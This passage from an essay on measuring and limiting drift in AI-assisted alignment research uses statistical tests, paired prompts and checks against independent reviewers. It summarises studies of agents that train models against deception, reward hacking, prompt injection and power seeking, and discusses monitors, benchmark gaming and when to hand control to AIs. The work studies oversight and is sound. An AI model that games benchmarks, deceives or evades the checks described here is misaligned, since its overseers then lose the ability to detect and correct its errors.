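The cusum chart detects shifts of half to one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-point chart. The single-point chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so factories often run both. A research team has the same reason to keep reviewing single answers.

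But with these common settings, the cusum is no better than the single-point chart at detecting a shift of 0.1. Its allowance of 0.5 is five times the bias, so the total keeps falling back to zero. The team has to tune the chart to the size of bias it is worried about. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for another statistics program, gives formulas for this. For a shift of 0.1, a 5% false-alarm setting and 80% power, they give an allowance of 0.05 and a limit of about 35. By a standard approximation, if *d* is 0.1, such a chart signals after about 520 answers on average. If there is no bias, it signals about once every 3,100 answers. By the time the chart detected the bias, the team in the running example would have misplaced about 520 hours.

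A team can also make the chart more sensitive after changing its AI or its prompts. The textbook describes a "head start," in which the total begins at half the limit instead of zero. With the example's settings, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35. False alarms become slightly more frequent, coming on average every 430 measurements instead of every 465.

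With a newer approach, the team can check the results as often as it likes and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each of the AI's choices, bets a tenth of their money at even odds that the AI will pick behavioral tests. If the AI really picks each side half the time, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. A second gambler bets on activations in the same way. If the team raises an alarm when either gambler reaches $40, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the program never ends. When the AI picks behavioral tests 55% of the time, the first gambler reaches $40 after about 740 choices on average.

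Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this method to check whether a model had changed. They removed the safety training from three small open models in stages and scored how toxic each version's writing was. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time. False alarms stayed below 5%. The test also has an adjustable tolerance, so it can ignore changes too small to matter.

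A test like this would help a team whose AI provider updates a model without notice. But it only compares the model with its earlier version, so if both versions are biased toward behavioral tests by one hour, their answers match and the comparison doesn't detect the bias.

### Choosing a reference point

All of these tests depend on the reference point used to measure errors. If it shares the AI's bias, for example because a reviewer with the same bias defined the ideal answer, the signed errors will average zero, and collecting more answers will make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that the AI is unbiased.

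Asking an AI the same questions again can show that its overall lean isn't due to chance, but not whether the lean is a bias. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had an AI recommend a political party to each of 6,022 people, then repeated the exercise. The AI gave the same recommendation 85% of the time, and each party's share of the recommendations was practically identical in both rounds. Deciding whether the lean was a bias required comparing it with something else, such as how people actually voted or what an expert model recommended. The AI agreed with the expert model for only 67% of people.

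A team can estimate the AI's bias with paired prompts, which ask the same question twice with the two sides swapped. If the evidence in the first version justifies moving some number of hours toward behavioral tests, the evidence in the second justifies moving the same number toward activations. The team then adds the two answers, counting hours moved toward behavioral tests as positive and hours moved toward activations as negative. The justified hours cancel, so the team doesn't need to know how many there were, and the sum is twice the bias plus noise. For example, if the AI moves 13 hours toward behavioral tests in one version and 11 hours toward activations in the other, the sum is +2, and the estimated bias is one hour toward behavioral tests.

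About 393 pairs, or 785 answers, give an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1. The total is the same as before, but nobody acts on these answers, so the program doesn't drift while the test runs. A team could test an AI this way before asking it any real questions. The main work is writing hundreds of pairs that are realistic in both versions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair asked for help from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model treated them with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

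These scores don't show which side an uneven pair favored. If 5% of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, that would be about 68 pairs. If 34 favored each side, there would be no overall lean, but a split of 50 to 18 would be strong evidence of one. To tell these cases apart, a research team would have to record which side each uneven pair favored.

The grader can also add its own bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs in a subsample, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Agreement doesn't rule out shared errors, though, and the graders sometimes used different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. In a medical setting, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*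 (2025) found that a result could be statistically significant with one AI grader and differ substantially with another. It recommends using several graders and reporting how often they agree. A team can avoid most of this problem by asking for answers as a number of hours, which need no grader.

Paired prompts work best when both sides deserve the same treatment, as political parties arguably do. Probes and behavioral tests are less interchangeable. If probes fail more often on new data, an AI should be more cautious about a good probe result than about an equally good behavioral one. The paired prompts would show that caution as a lean toward behavioral tests, and someone would still have to decide whether it was justified.

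Swapping the sides can also hide a bias. Suppose the AI favors quick experiments too much, and probe experiments usually take longer than behavioral tests. This bias pushes the real program toward behavioral tests. But if the team swaps the running times along with everything else, each side is the quick one in half of the prompts, and the effect cancels out.

A second possibility is to ask the AI about completed projects it has not seen and compare its answers with what turned out to work. This comes closer to measuring error because it checks the answers against actual results. It also requires no new experiments if those results already exist.

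The supply of such projects is limited. If recent papers yield usable questions at the rate Trehan and Chopra found, getting 785 questions would take about 400 papers. Each new model is also trained on later data, which makes some of the old questions useless. A company could add its own unpublished projects, including failures, though few companies will have hundreds on one axis.

Testing against finished research also misses any bias that the AI shares with the people who chose the projects. If researchers neglected probes for ten years, there will be few results to show that an AI neglects them too. A team can reduce this problem by using only projects in which researchers tried both options, as Wen and colleagues did when they compared competing ideas, but it then learns little about the options nobody tried.

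**Registered forecasts.** The AI can also predict the result of an experiment before the team runs it. The result can't have leaked into the training data, and nobody can adjust the prediction afterward. In Kanke's study of such forecasts, five proposals from one agent cost about $15 on average, and each experiment could use one processor for up to 45 minutes. At those rates, 785 forecasts would cost about $2,400 plus up to 590 hours of processor time. For large models, each experiment could cost far more.

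Only a difference between the two sides causes drift, so the team has to compare the AI's average error on probe experiments with its average error on behavioral ones. Detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between two equal groups takes about 3,140 forecasts, four times as many as detecting an average error of that size. The team also has to run the experiments that the AI ranks last, as Kanke did, or the hot stove effect will hide any undue pessimism.

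Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on how the AI defined success. In one case, four sets of proposals included the same kind of test, and all three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. But three of the sets had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. If an AI set tougher thresholds for probes, its probabilities could be accurate and probes would still look worse in the record. Checking forecasts also doesn't reveal bias about which results matter, because an AI may predict every result correctly and still recommend the wrong experiments.

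**Questions answered without AI.** The team can randomly assign some of its real questions to people who don't consult the AI. Random assignment makes the two groups of questions similar on average, so a difference between the answers reflects who answered them. Of the four methods, only this one compares the AI with an alternative on the team's own questions, including those with no known answer.

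The test also takes a lot of expert time. At two expert consultations a week, 100 human answers take about a year. If people answer 100 of the year's 400 questions and the AI answers the other 300, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.32, or 3.2 hours per answer. This assumes that every question has the same ideal answer and that people's answers are as noisy as the AI's. If the ideal varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 hours, the detectable lean rises to about 7 hours. The team could remove that variation by having the AI also answer the 100 questions that people answer, without showing anyone its answers.

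People may also be a poor reference point. They may already share the AI's bias, or they may pick it up by working with the AI, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. A team that wants an independent comparison group should recruit it early, or from people who rarely use the AI.

These methods miss different things, so a team learns more by using two of them than by collecting a larger sample with one. Suppose paired prompts show that the AI favors behavioral tests over probes. If finished projects also show that this lean leads to worse choices, the team has good evidence of a bias. Without that second result, the AI may favor behavioral tests because of something it knows about probes.

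### Hiring audits and drug trials

Economists have tested employers with a version of paired prompts. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and assigned other details at random. Employers contacted the applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

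Nobody could have found this gap by reviewing one decision at a time. Employers contacted only about 24% of all applicants, so it was not suspicious when any one applicant heard nothing. The gap is about 0.05 standard deviations of a single outcome, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 13,000 independent applications.

The experiment was large enough to estimate the overall gap precisely, but identifying which companies discriminated was much harder. Each company received up to 1,000 applications, enough to reliably detect a gap only if it was at least about 7 or 8 percentage points, or somewhat less because the paired applications went to the same jobs. Kline and colleagues therefore used the results from all the companies to judge each one. They set a false discovery rate of 5%, which means that on average no more than 5% of the companies they flag should be ones that don't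 discriminate. They flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants, and these companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The results for gender show why a team should also look at subgroups. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often. But some companies favored men and others favored women, so the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. An AI's biases on different kinds of questions could also cancel out in the overall average, even if some affected more important decisions than others.

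Research AIs are easier to audit than employers because a team can send a model thousands of questions in a day, without inventing applicants or waiting 30 days for a reply. But the hiring study could randomize names without changing qualifications, whereas changing "probe" to "behavioral test" changes the experiment. Kline and colleagues also note that an audit of first contacts can miss discrimination later in hiring. Similarly, a paired-prompt test of the AI's first suggestions could miss a bias that appears only after weeks of work on a project.

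In medicine, combining many studies showed a shared lean that the standard review of each study didn't explain. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report results that favored the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions.

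Reviewers of medical studies use standard checks for risk of bias, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and whether they reported outcomes selectively. On most of these checks, Cochrane found no difference between industry-funded studies and other studies. The industry-funded studies did better on blinding, keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who used only these checks would have had no reason to trust the industry-funded studies less.

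The difference in outcomes is easy to detect with enough studies, though no single favorable study could reveal it. If half of the studies without industry funding were favorable, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-funded ones were. Comparing about 210 studies of each kind would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

However, the comparison is weaker than the hiring audit because nobody assigned funding at random. Companies may pay for trials of products they already expect to work, in which case some of the gap reflects good choices rather than bias. Lundh and colleagues attribute the gap to biases that the standard checks can't explain, but they rate the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They also found that industry-funded studies were less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their own results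 (a ratio of 0.83), which is harder to attribute to better products.

A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern, with results favoring the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures may be high partly because researchers cite successful trials more often. They also have the same weakness as the Cochrane comparison, and a research team that compares AI-guided projects with other projects would face it too. Unless the team randomly assigns projects to use the AI, the two groups could differ even if the AI has no bias, because researchers might ask it for help mainly with certain kinds of project.

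### Axes that nobody thought to test

So far the team has known which axis to check. But its AI may give good advice on activations and behavior while leaning toward small models, short experiments or optimistic readings. The team can score each answer on many axes, so it doesn't need a separate set of answers for each one. It does need a stricter threshold, because an unbiased AI tested on 100 axes at the 5% level will fail about five of them by chance.

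The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of axes. For 100 axes, each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.48. The number of answers needed rises in proportion to the square of the threshold plus 0.84:

| Axes tested | Answers needed for a *d* of 0.1 | Compared with one axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,330 | 1.7 times |
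| 100 | 1,870 | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 3.1 times |

Testing a long list therefore takes few extra answers. A team that can tolerate some false alarms needs even fewer if it limits the false discovery rate, as Kline and colleagues did. Scoring is the larger burden, because rating 1,870 answers on 100 axes takes 187,000 judgments. An AI would probably have to make most of them, and if it shares the biases of the AI being tested, it may score a biased answer as neutral.

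The list can't include an axis that nobody has thought of, however long it is. Suppose all the AI's answers assume that deception shows up when the team studies one model at a time. If nobody on the team has considered deception that appears only when several models work together, nobody will score the answers for it. The test will find no bias on any of its 100 axes, and the program will keep missing the problem.

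A team can also search for axes by training a classifier to tell the AI's answers from those of independent researchers. Any feature the classifier relies on is a candidate axis. Many candidates will be harmless differences in style, since reviewers in the study by Zhong and colleagues recognized most AI proposals as AI-written. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for biases, the team should search one half of the answers and test what it finds on the other half. If the search produces a single candidate, this takes about 1,570 answers to detect a *d* of 0.1, fewer than testing a list of 100 axes would take.

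The search may still miss the bias that matters. A weak bias is hard to pick out among hundreds of possible patterns, and a classifier that compares the AI's answers with people's can't detect an assumption they share. For example, it would detect that the AI neglects interacting models only if some of the independent researchers had thought to study them.

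## What corrects a drifting program, and how much bias it can tolerate

The correction rate, *k*, is 1 − *a* in the feedback equation. As long as *k* is above zero, drift levels off at *d*/*k*. With the running example's one-hour bias and a correction rate of 10% per answer, that limit is 10 hours.

Doubling *k* lowers this limit as much as halving *d*, so a team that can't make its AI less biased can still protect itself by finding its own errors sooner.

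In practice, correction comes in occasional large steps. If a team gets one informative result for every 20 answers, and each result removes half of the drift, the drift eventually cycles between 20 and 40 hours. With only one informative result for every 100 answers, the drift cycles between 100 and 200 hours.

### Where correction comes from

An experiment reduces drift if its result can contradict the program's direction and the team acts on it. For example, the team could plant deception in 50 models, run probes and behavioral tests on all of them, and count how many each method catches. If probes catch clearly more, the team has a reason to move hours back to them. Finding that one more behavioral test catches some deception would not be a reason to move hours, because that result is consistent with almost any division of hours between the two methods.

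Replication corrects errors that vary between attempts, such as a lucky run or a mistake in the code, but not an assumption that every attempt shares. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research gives an example from neuroscience, where published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter differ by a factor of ten. Repeating both experiments would confirm both figures. The commenter thinks one of the experiments really measures something else, and someone has to question what it measures to find that out.

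A research program gets its most direct correction when its results fail in use, but those failures can be dangerous. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill someone, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients.

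Griffin argues that this trade-off is less severe in research on making AI more capable. A developer could train an AI to make money by giving it a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company to run. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher financial and legal risk, but the developer can usually survive a failure and try again. Even vague work, such as writing a document about company culture, eventually affects something measurable like profit. In alignment, the most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, and nobody could count on a second attempt.

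### How much feedback alignment research gets

Bowkis and colleagues conclude from this that alignment can't rely on trial and error. They accept that science has usually corrected its mistakes through repeated testing, but say this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. They add that a field's reliability can fall as well as rise. At any moment, most of the alignment literature could be wrong without researchers knowing, and an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

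Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research improves a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science needs more judgment, but experiments and mathematics constrain that judgment. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual in this sense, because it made predictions that others could test.

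Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have evaluated fairly well in biology and physics. He worries more about conceptual work, such as describing new threats or planning an overall strategy, because people have a poor record of settling such questions. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

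He also expects automated experiments to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy problems and test whether its skill carries over to medium ones, as evidence of whether it would carry over to hard ones. One objection is that an AI that has learned what looks right to people would pass this test as easily as one that has learned what is right. Another is that drift often consists of omissions, which are hard to check for. If an AI points out a gap in a research plan, people can usually check whether the gap is real, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they have little to check.

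The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because *k* depends on the question. Experiments can test whether a probe catches planted deception in a small model, so a wrong answer may last only until the next experiment. Bowkis and colleagues have in mind questions like whether the same probe would work on a much more capable successor, for which *k* may be close to zero until it is too late. The choice between activations and behavior depends on both questions. Learning how smoothly AI systems change from one generation to the next, which Griffin names as a crux, could narrow the disagreement. If successive models are similar, today's results will probably apply better to tomorrow's models.

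### Research in which every attempt gets a score

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, from August 2026, show what strong feedback can do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the project in full. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models, with two to seven billion parameters. They worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time:

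- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief);
- jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests);
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data);
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success);
- concealing uncertainty.

For each attempt, an agent described a method in writing before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers, and another check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

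The score on each benchmark was the share of the safety gap closed, meaning the improvement divided by the distance from the starting score to a perfect one. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which a single low share reduces more than it reduces an ordinary average. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

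Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The human comparison group was 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average across runs, while the ideas of six human researchers averaged 20%, but that contrast is misleading because it compares the best of about 150 scored methods with the average of six ideas that the researchers never got to test.

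The best human idea and the best AI idea for reducing deception also shared a core approach, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. So the agents' advantage may come more from feedback than from better judgment about where to start.

Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents either, even when Chen and colleagues gave a different idea to each of five agents working together on jailbreaks. These agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and most later methods belonged to one family. A high correction rate should produce this result, because a program that gets frequent, clear scores soon loses the effects of its starting point.

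A strong habit could produce the same convergence. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one technique that was already prominent in the literature. But on two other failures, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better, so the scores corrected at least some of their preferences.

### What a benchmark leaves uncorrected

A benchmark pulls a program toward whatever earns the highest score, which may not be what the team wants. Let *m* be the distance between that point and the ideal. If each step removes a fraction *k* of the program's distance from the benchmark's point, the long-run drift is:

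*m* + *d*/*k*

Better feedback shrinks only the second term. If a benchmark that measures only behavior pulls the team 300 hours too far toward behavioral tests, raising the correction rate from 10% to 50% reduces the drift only from 310 hours to 302.

Chen and colleagues saw this when they gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams each optimized a different benchmark, and their gains barely carried over to the other benchmarks. Using several benchmarks that measure different things reduces *m*, but only if they don't all share the same blind spot.

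Raising a method's leaderboard score can also stop being useful. Chen and colleagues ran Petri, a tool in which one AI simulates conversations to provoke bad behavior, on four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard. On a scale where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. The top method was not measurably better than the middle one in this broader test. However, four methods are too few to show where the gains end, and the prompt injection score still improved slightly, from 2.5 to 2.1.

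The check on general abilities missed a pattern much like the one per-answer review misses. All ten final methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but each method passed because the check could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, ten independent changes would all go the same way once in 512 times. The ten comparisons aren't fully independent, since they used five underlying models and the same 200 prompts. With only five independent comparisons, the figure would be one in 16. Either way, the shared direction of the changes is a warning that doesn't show up when each method is checked separately.

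In a test closer to handing over alignment in stages, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agent optimized the Petri score, so a good score was no longer independent evidence that the method worked. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are only proxies for real-world behavior, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

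### When no single decision matters much

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an argument in 2021 that seems to answer much of the worry about drift. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small group of decisions can do much harm. In such situations, the developer needs the AI to behave well only on average, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Nobody has to predict every situation the AI will face. When something changes, the AI may give poor answers for a while, but retraining on those cases fixes the problem before the losses add up.

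More precisely, let *ρ* be the most that any one decision can cost, *L* the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, to about:

*ρ* × *L* × √*T*

This is possible because the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision, where a decision's loss is the value lost if every later decision is a good one. A standard result about learning from a stream of examples shows that such a sum can grow no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. The proof covers simpler learning problems than training a neural network, but Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar there.

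If each answer can lose at most 10 hours and the AI is retrained after every answer, the limit on total loss, ignoring constant factors, is 200 hours after 400 answers and 2,000 hours after 40,000. The limit on average loss therefore falls from half an hour per answer to three minutes. In the additive model, this would correspond to a bias that shrinks as the AI learns. If the one-hour bias fell in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of answers so far, it would add up to about 39 hours over 400 answers instead of 400 hours, and the total would grow no faster than the total from noise.

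This argument depends on an overseer whose evaluations of the AI's answers are right on average. That is true even for a program made up of narrow answers, which seems like an ideal case because each answer moves only a few hours. Random errors by the overseer slow the learning but mostly cancel out, while a consistent bias does not. If the overseer places the ideal one hour too far toward behavioral tests, retraining teaches the AI to do the same, and 400 answers again produce 400 hours of drift. Researchers who hope that a new safety method works could easily have such a bias.

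Christiano proposed the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective, and he warns that things could still deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand.

The argument can also fail because of delay. If the team retrains its AI only once every 100 answers, the formula gives no useful guarantee until about the 10,000th answer, because before then the limit is higher than the worst possible loss. Some research decisions also aren't low-stakes, since a few answers may determine whether the team drops probes altogether or whether a company deploys the next model.

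### How many answers may pass between checks

If nothing corrects a program between independent checks, a team can calculate how long it may safely go without one. Let *D* be the largest drift it is willing to accept, in units of the noise. Bias adds *d* per answer, so the number of answers between checks can be at most:

*D*/*d*

In the running example, a team might accept 200 hours of drift, or 2% of the year's work for five people. With 10 hours of noise per answer, *D* is 20, so a *d* of 0.1 allows 200 answers between checks. A team that asks 400 questions a year would need a check every six months, while one that asks 25 a day would need a check every eight working days. It therefore makes more sense to schedule checks by the number of answers than by the calendar.

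Here, a check means that someone who doesn't share the AI's bias measures the drift and the team then corrects it. The next table compares this allowance with the number of answers an aggregate test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

| Bias (*d*) | Answers until bias adds 200 hours | Answers needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 785 |
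| 0.05 | 400 | 3,140 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 19,600 |

If the bias is below about 0.39, the team would reach its limit before it could reliably detect the bias from its own program's answers. It should therefore estimate *d* in advance, using test questions whose answers nobody acts on, such as paired prompts. If 400 test answers show no lean, the true *d* could still be as high as about 0.1, the edge of a 95% confidence interval, so the team can allow about 200 answers. Doubling that allowance to about 400 takes four times as many test answers, or 1,600.

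The formula covers only the average drift, and noise can add to it. Over 200 answers, noise typically moves the program by another 141 hours. To be 95% sure of staying within 200 hours, the team would have to check after only 66 answers.

Correction between checks relaxes the limit. If *k* is at least *d*/*D*, the average drift never exceeds *D*. In the example, a correction rate of only 0.5% per answer is enough. A modest amount of real feedback can therefore do as much as a demanding review schedule, provided it pulls the program toward the right place.

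The allowance is too large when a program can make an irreversible decision, such as dropping any approach that falls ten results behind. A five-point lean by itself would take 100 choices to produce that gap, but noise reduces the average to 76. The team would have to set *D* well below the gap that triggers that decision.

### Measures that limit drift

A team can reduce the bias, raise the correction rate or limit how many AI answers build on one another:

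| Measure | What it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the AI after paired-prompt tests | Lowers *d* | Biases on axes nobody tested |
| Giving people a random share of the questions | Fewer AI answers | Biases that people share with the AI |
| Restarting from a fixed baseline | Fewer answers that build on one another | The bias in each new answer |
| Reopening dropped directions at random | Raises *k* | Directions nobody has proposed |
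| Condensing research for human review | Raises *k*, if the reviewers are independent | Work the program never did |

A team can reduce drift by periodically restarting from a fixed baseline. It gives a fresh copy of the AI the original goals and the raw results, but not the current plan or the notes that led to it, so that earlier advice doesn't influence later advice. With a carry-over of 1.01, restarting every 50 answers would cut the drift after 400 answers from about 5,250 hours to about 516, if each restart fully breaks the feedback. Some drift would remain because the fresh copy has the same bias, and because an independent reviewer would still have to restore the hours the neglected approach has lost.

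A restart also has to remove anything that could carry old preferences forward. Each attempt by Chen and colleagues' agents began in a new session, but the agents kept a memory file and could read a shared leaderboard, so old preferences could carry over. Their scoring did have a fixed baseline, since it compared every method with the same untrained model. A research team can do the same by comparing each plan with the original division of effort as well as with last week's plan, and requiring a reason for the total change since the start.

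A team could reopen dropped approaches at random by setting aside 10% of its computing slots and dividing them by lot among all the approaches it has considered. With two approaches and 400 slots, a dropped approach would get about 20 new results, enough to reveal a large mistake but not a small one. The choice has to be random because an AI that undervalues probes would probably not choose to reopen them.

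Chen and colleagues tried a related measure by training only on methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. For power seeking, the surprising method scored about as well on the benchmarks as the usual one and was much safer in the Petri conversations. For sycophancy, it scored better on the benchmarks but did worse in the conversations. So in one of the two cases, power seeking, the agents' ordinary preferences had kept them from a better method, and the difference didn't show in the benchmark scores. The jailbreak runs lost variety early, which suggests that a team should keep reserving slots throughout a program.

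Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a second agent, reading nothing else, could predict the conclusions of the original work. People could then check a handful of studies thoroughly instead of skimming hundreds, and would have fewer correlations to track.

The proposal is still an idea for future research. Its scoring rule rewards a faithful summary, so if a program has run 300 behavioral tests and 20 probe studies, a perfect summary will have the same imbalance. Reviewers would also need to know which experiments the team considered but didn't run, and how many hours the team worked on each approach.

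### When to widen or withdraw deference

A team can use the tolerance calculation to decide which questions to leave to an AI. It can defer to the AI more on one kind of question when the highest plausible *d*, multiplied by the number of answers before the next independent check, is below *D*. If the team relies on feedback instead, it needs evidence that *k* is high enough and that the feedback measures the right thing. Questions about which training methods do best on several benchmarks may meet this standard well before questions about which alignment failures deserve a benchmark do.

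Good results on easily checked questions are weak grounds for deferring to AIs on other questions, because both *d* and *k* can change with the type of question. Redwood Research likewise suggests that people could keep making strategic choices until later AIs can take them over, even if current AIs are ready to do the rest of the work.

A team should go back to deferring to the AI on fewer questions when a check finds more drift than the team allowed for, or when the conditions behind its estimate of *d* no longer hold. A new model, for example, needs a new estimate. A benchmark stops correcting anything once every method passes it, and reviewers are no longer an independent check once they rely on the AI. The team can act on these changes before it has proof of a bias, because proof may take more answers than the allowance permits. It also needs people who can still do the work, so that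 it can return the questions to them.

Full deference is different because the developer may not be able to take it back. Redwood Research says that people would be in trouble at that point if the AI were seriously misaligned. In the "basin" Redwood hopes for, each generation of AI would correct some of the bias it inherited. If each generation removed half of that bias and added 0.05 of its own, *d* would settle at 0.1.

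The Redwood Research post estimates that AIs that start out well would probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over competing projects and other dangers. But it also says that measuring whether they have started out well enough is likely to be hard. Competition makes this worse, because every independent check takes time and a developer with a short lead has a reason to skip some. AIs might gain more time, perhaps by helping to negotiate with rivals, but a developer can't count on that when it decides whether to hand over control. The developer would have to settle *D*, and find evidence that *d* and *k* keep the drift below it, while people can still reverse the decision.
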